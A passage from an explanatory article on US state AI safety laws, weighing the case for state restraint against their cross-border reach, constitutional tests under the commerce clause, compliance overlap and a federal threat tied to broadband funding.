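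Other AI laws mainly protect the residents of the state that passes them. In the first half of 2026, for example, states including Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington enacted at least six laws restricting how health insurers use AI. If the broadband threat stopped a poor state from passing such a law, California's law would not protect that state's patients.

### The case for restraint

Some people would welcome fewer state AI laws, partly because a state's law can affect companies far outside it. New York's RAISE Act applies to any covered model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. A large Texas developer whose model is used in New York must therefore register there and help pay for the office that supervises it. Evans and Langworthy complained that this made New York a "de facto national regulator", according to S&P Global.

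The complaint about the laws' reach is accurate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have effectively set a national compliance standard, because developers will use the same systems in those states as everywhere else. If Illinois's audits delay a model or raise its price, customers in Ohio also wait longer or pay more, although they can't vote in Illinois.

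That probably doesn't make the laws unconstitutional. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law does not generally violate the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce unless it deliberately favours local businesses over outsiders. Under an older test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law fails if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock expects the safety laws to pass either test, because judges are unlikely to overrule a legislature's view of how much safety is worth. A state may therefore impose costs on people elsewhere, leaving Congress to decide whether it should.

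The benefits also cross state borders. A weapon made with a model's help could kill people in any state, and anyone can read the published frameworks. The three safety laws are similar enough that complying with all of them costs less than the sum of complying with each separately. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets all three deadlines, though it has to file with three state offices. An adviser at the accounting firm KPMG told S&P Global that most large companies were building their AI controls around international standards instead of tailoring them to each state. CCIA's concern about conflicting definitions and duties applies more to subjects such as chatbots, on which many more states have written their own rules.

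All three safety laws allow for a national standard, so states also don't have to hold back to leave room for one. California and New York can accept an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents in place of their own. Illinois will accept federal compliance in place of its whole law, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

Colorado's first law is the best argument for restraint. Its governor wanted it changed, Bullock thought it was a bad law, and companies spent two years preparing for rules that never took effect. A threat that made legislators think longer before passing something similar could do some good. But the order gives them little help in writing a better law. Legislators who chose a narrow disclosure law over a broad one like Colorado's could not be sure it would be any safer from the threat, because compelled disclosure is one of the two things Trump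 told Lutnick to look for.
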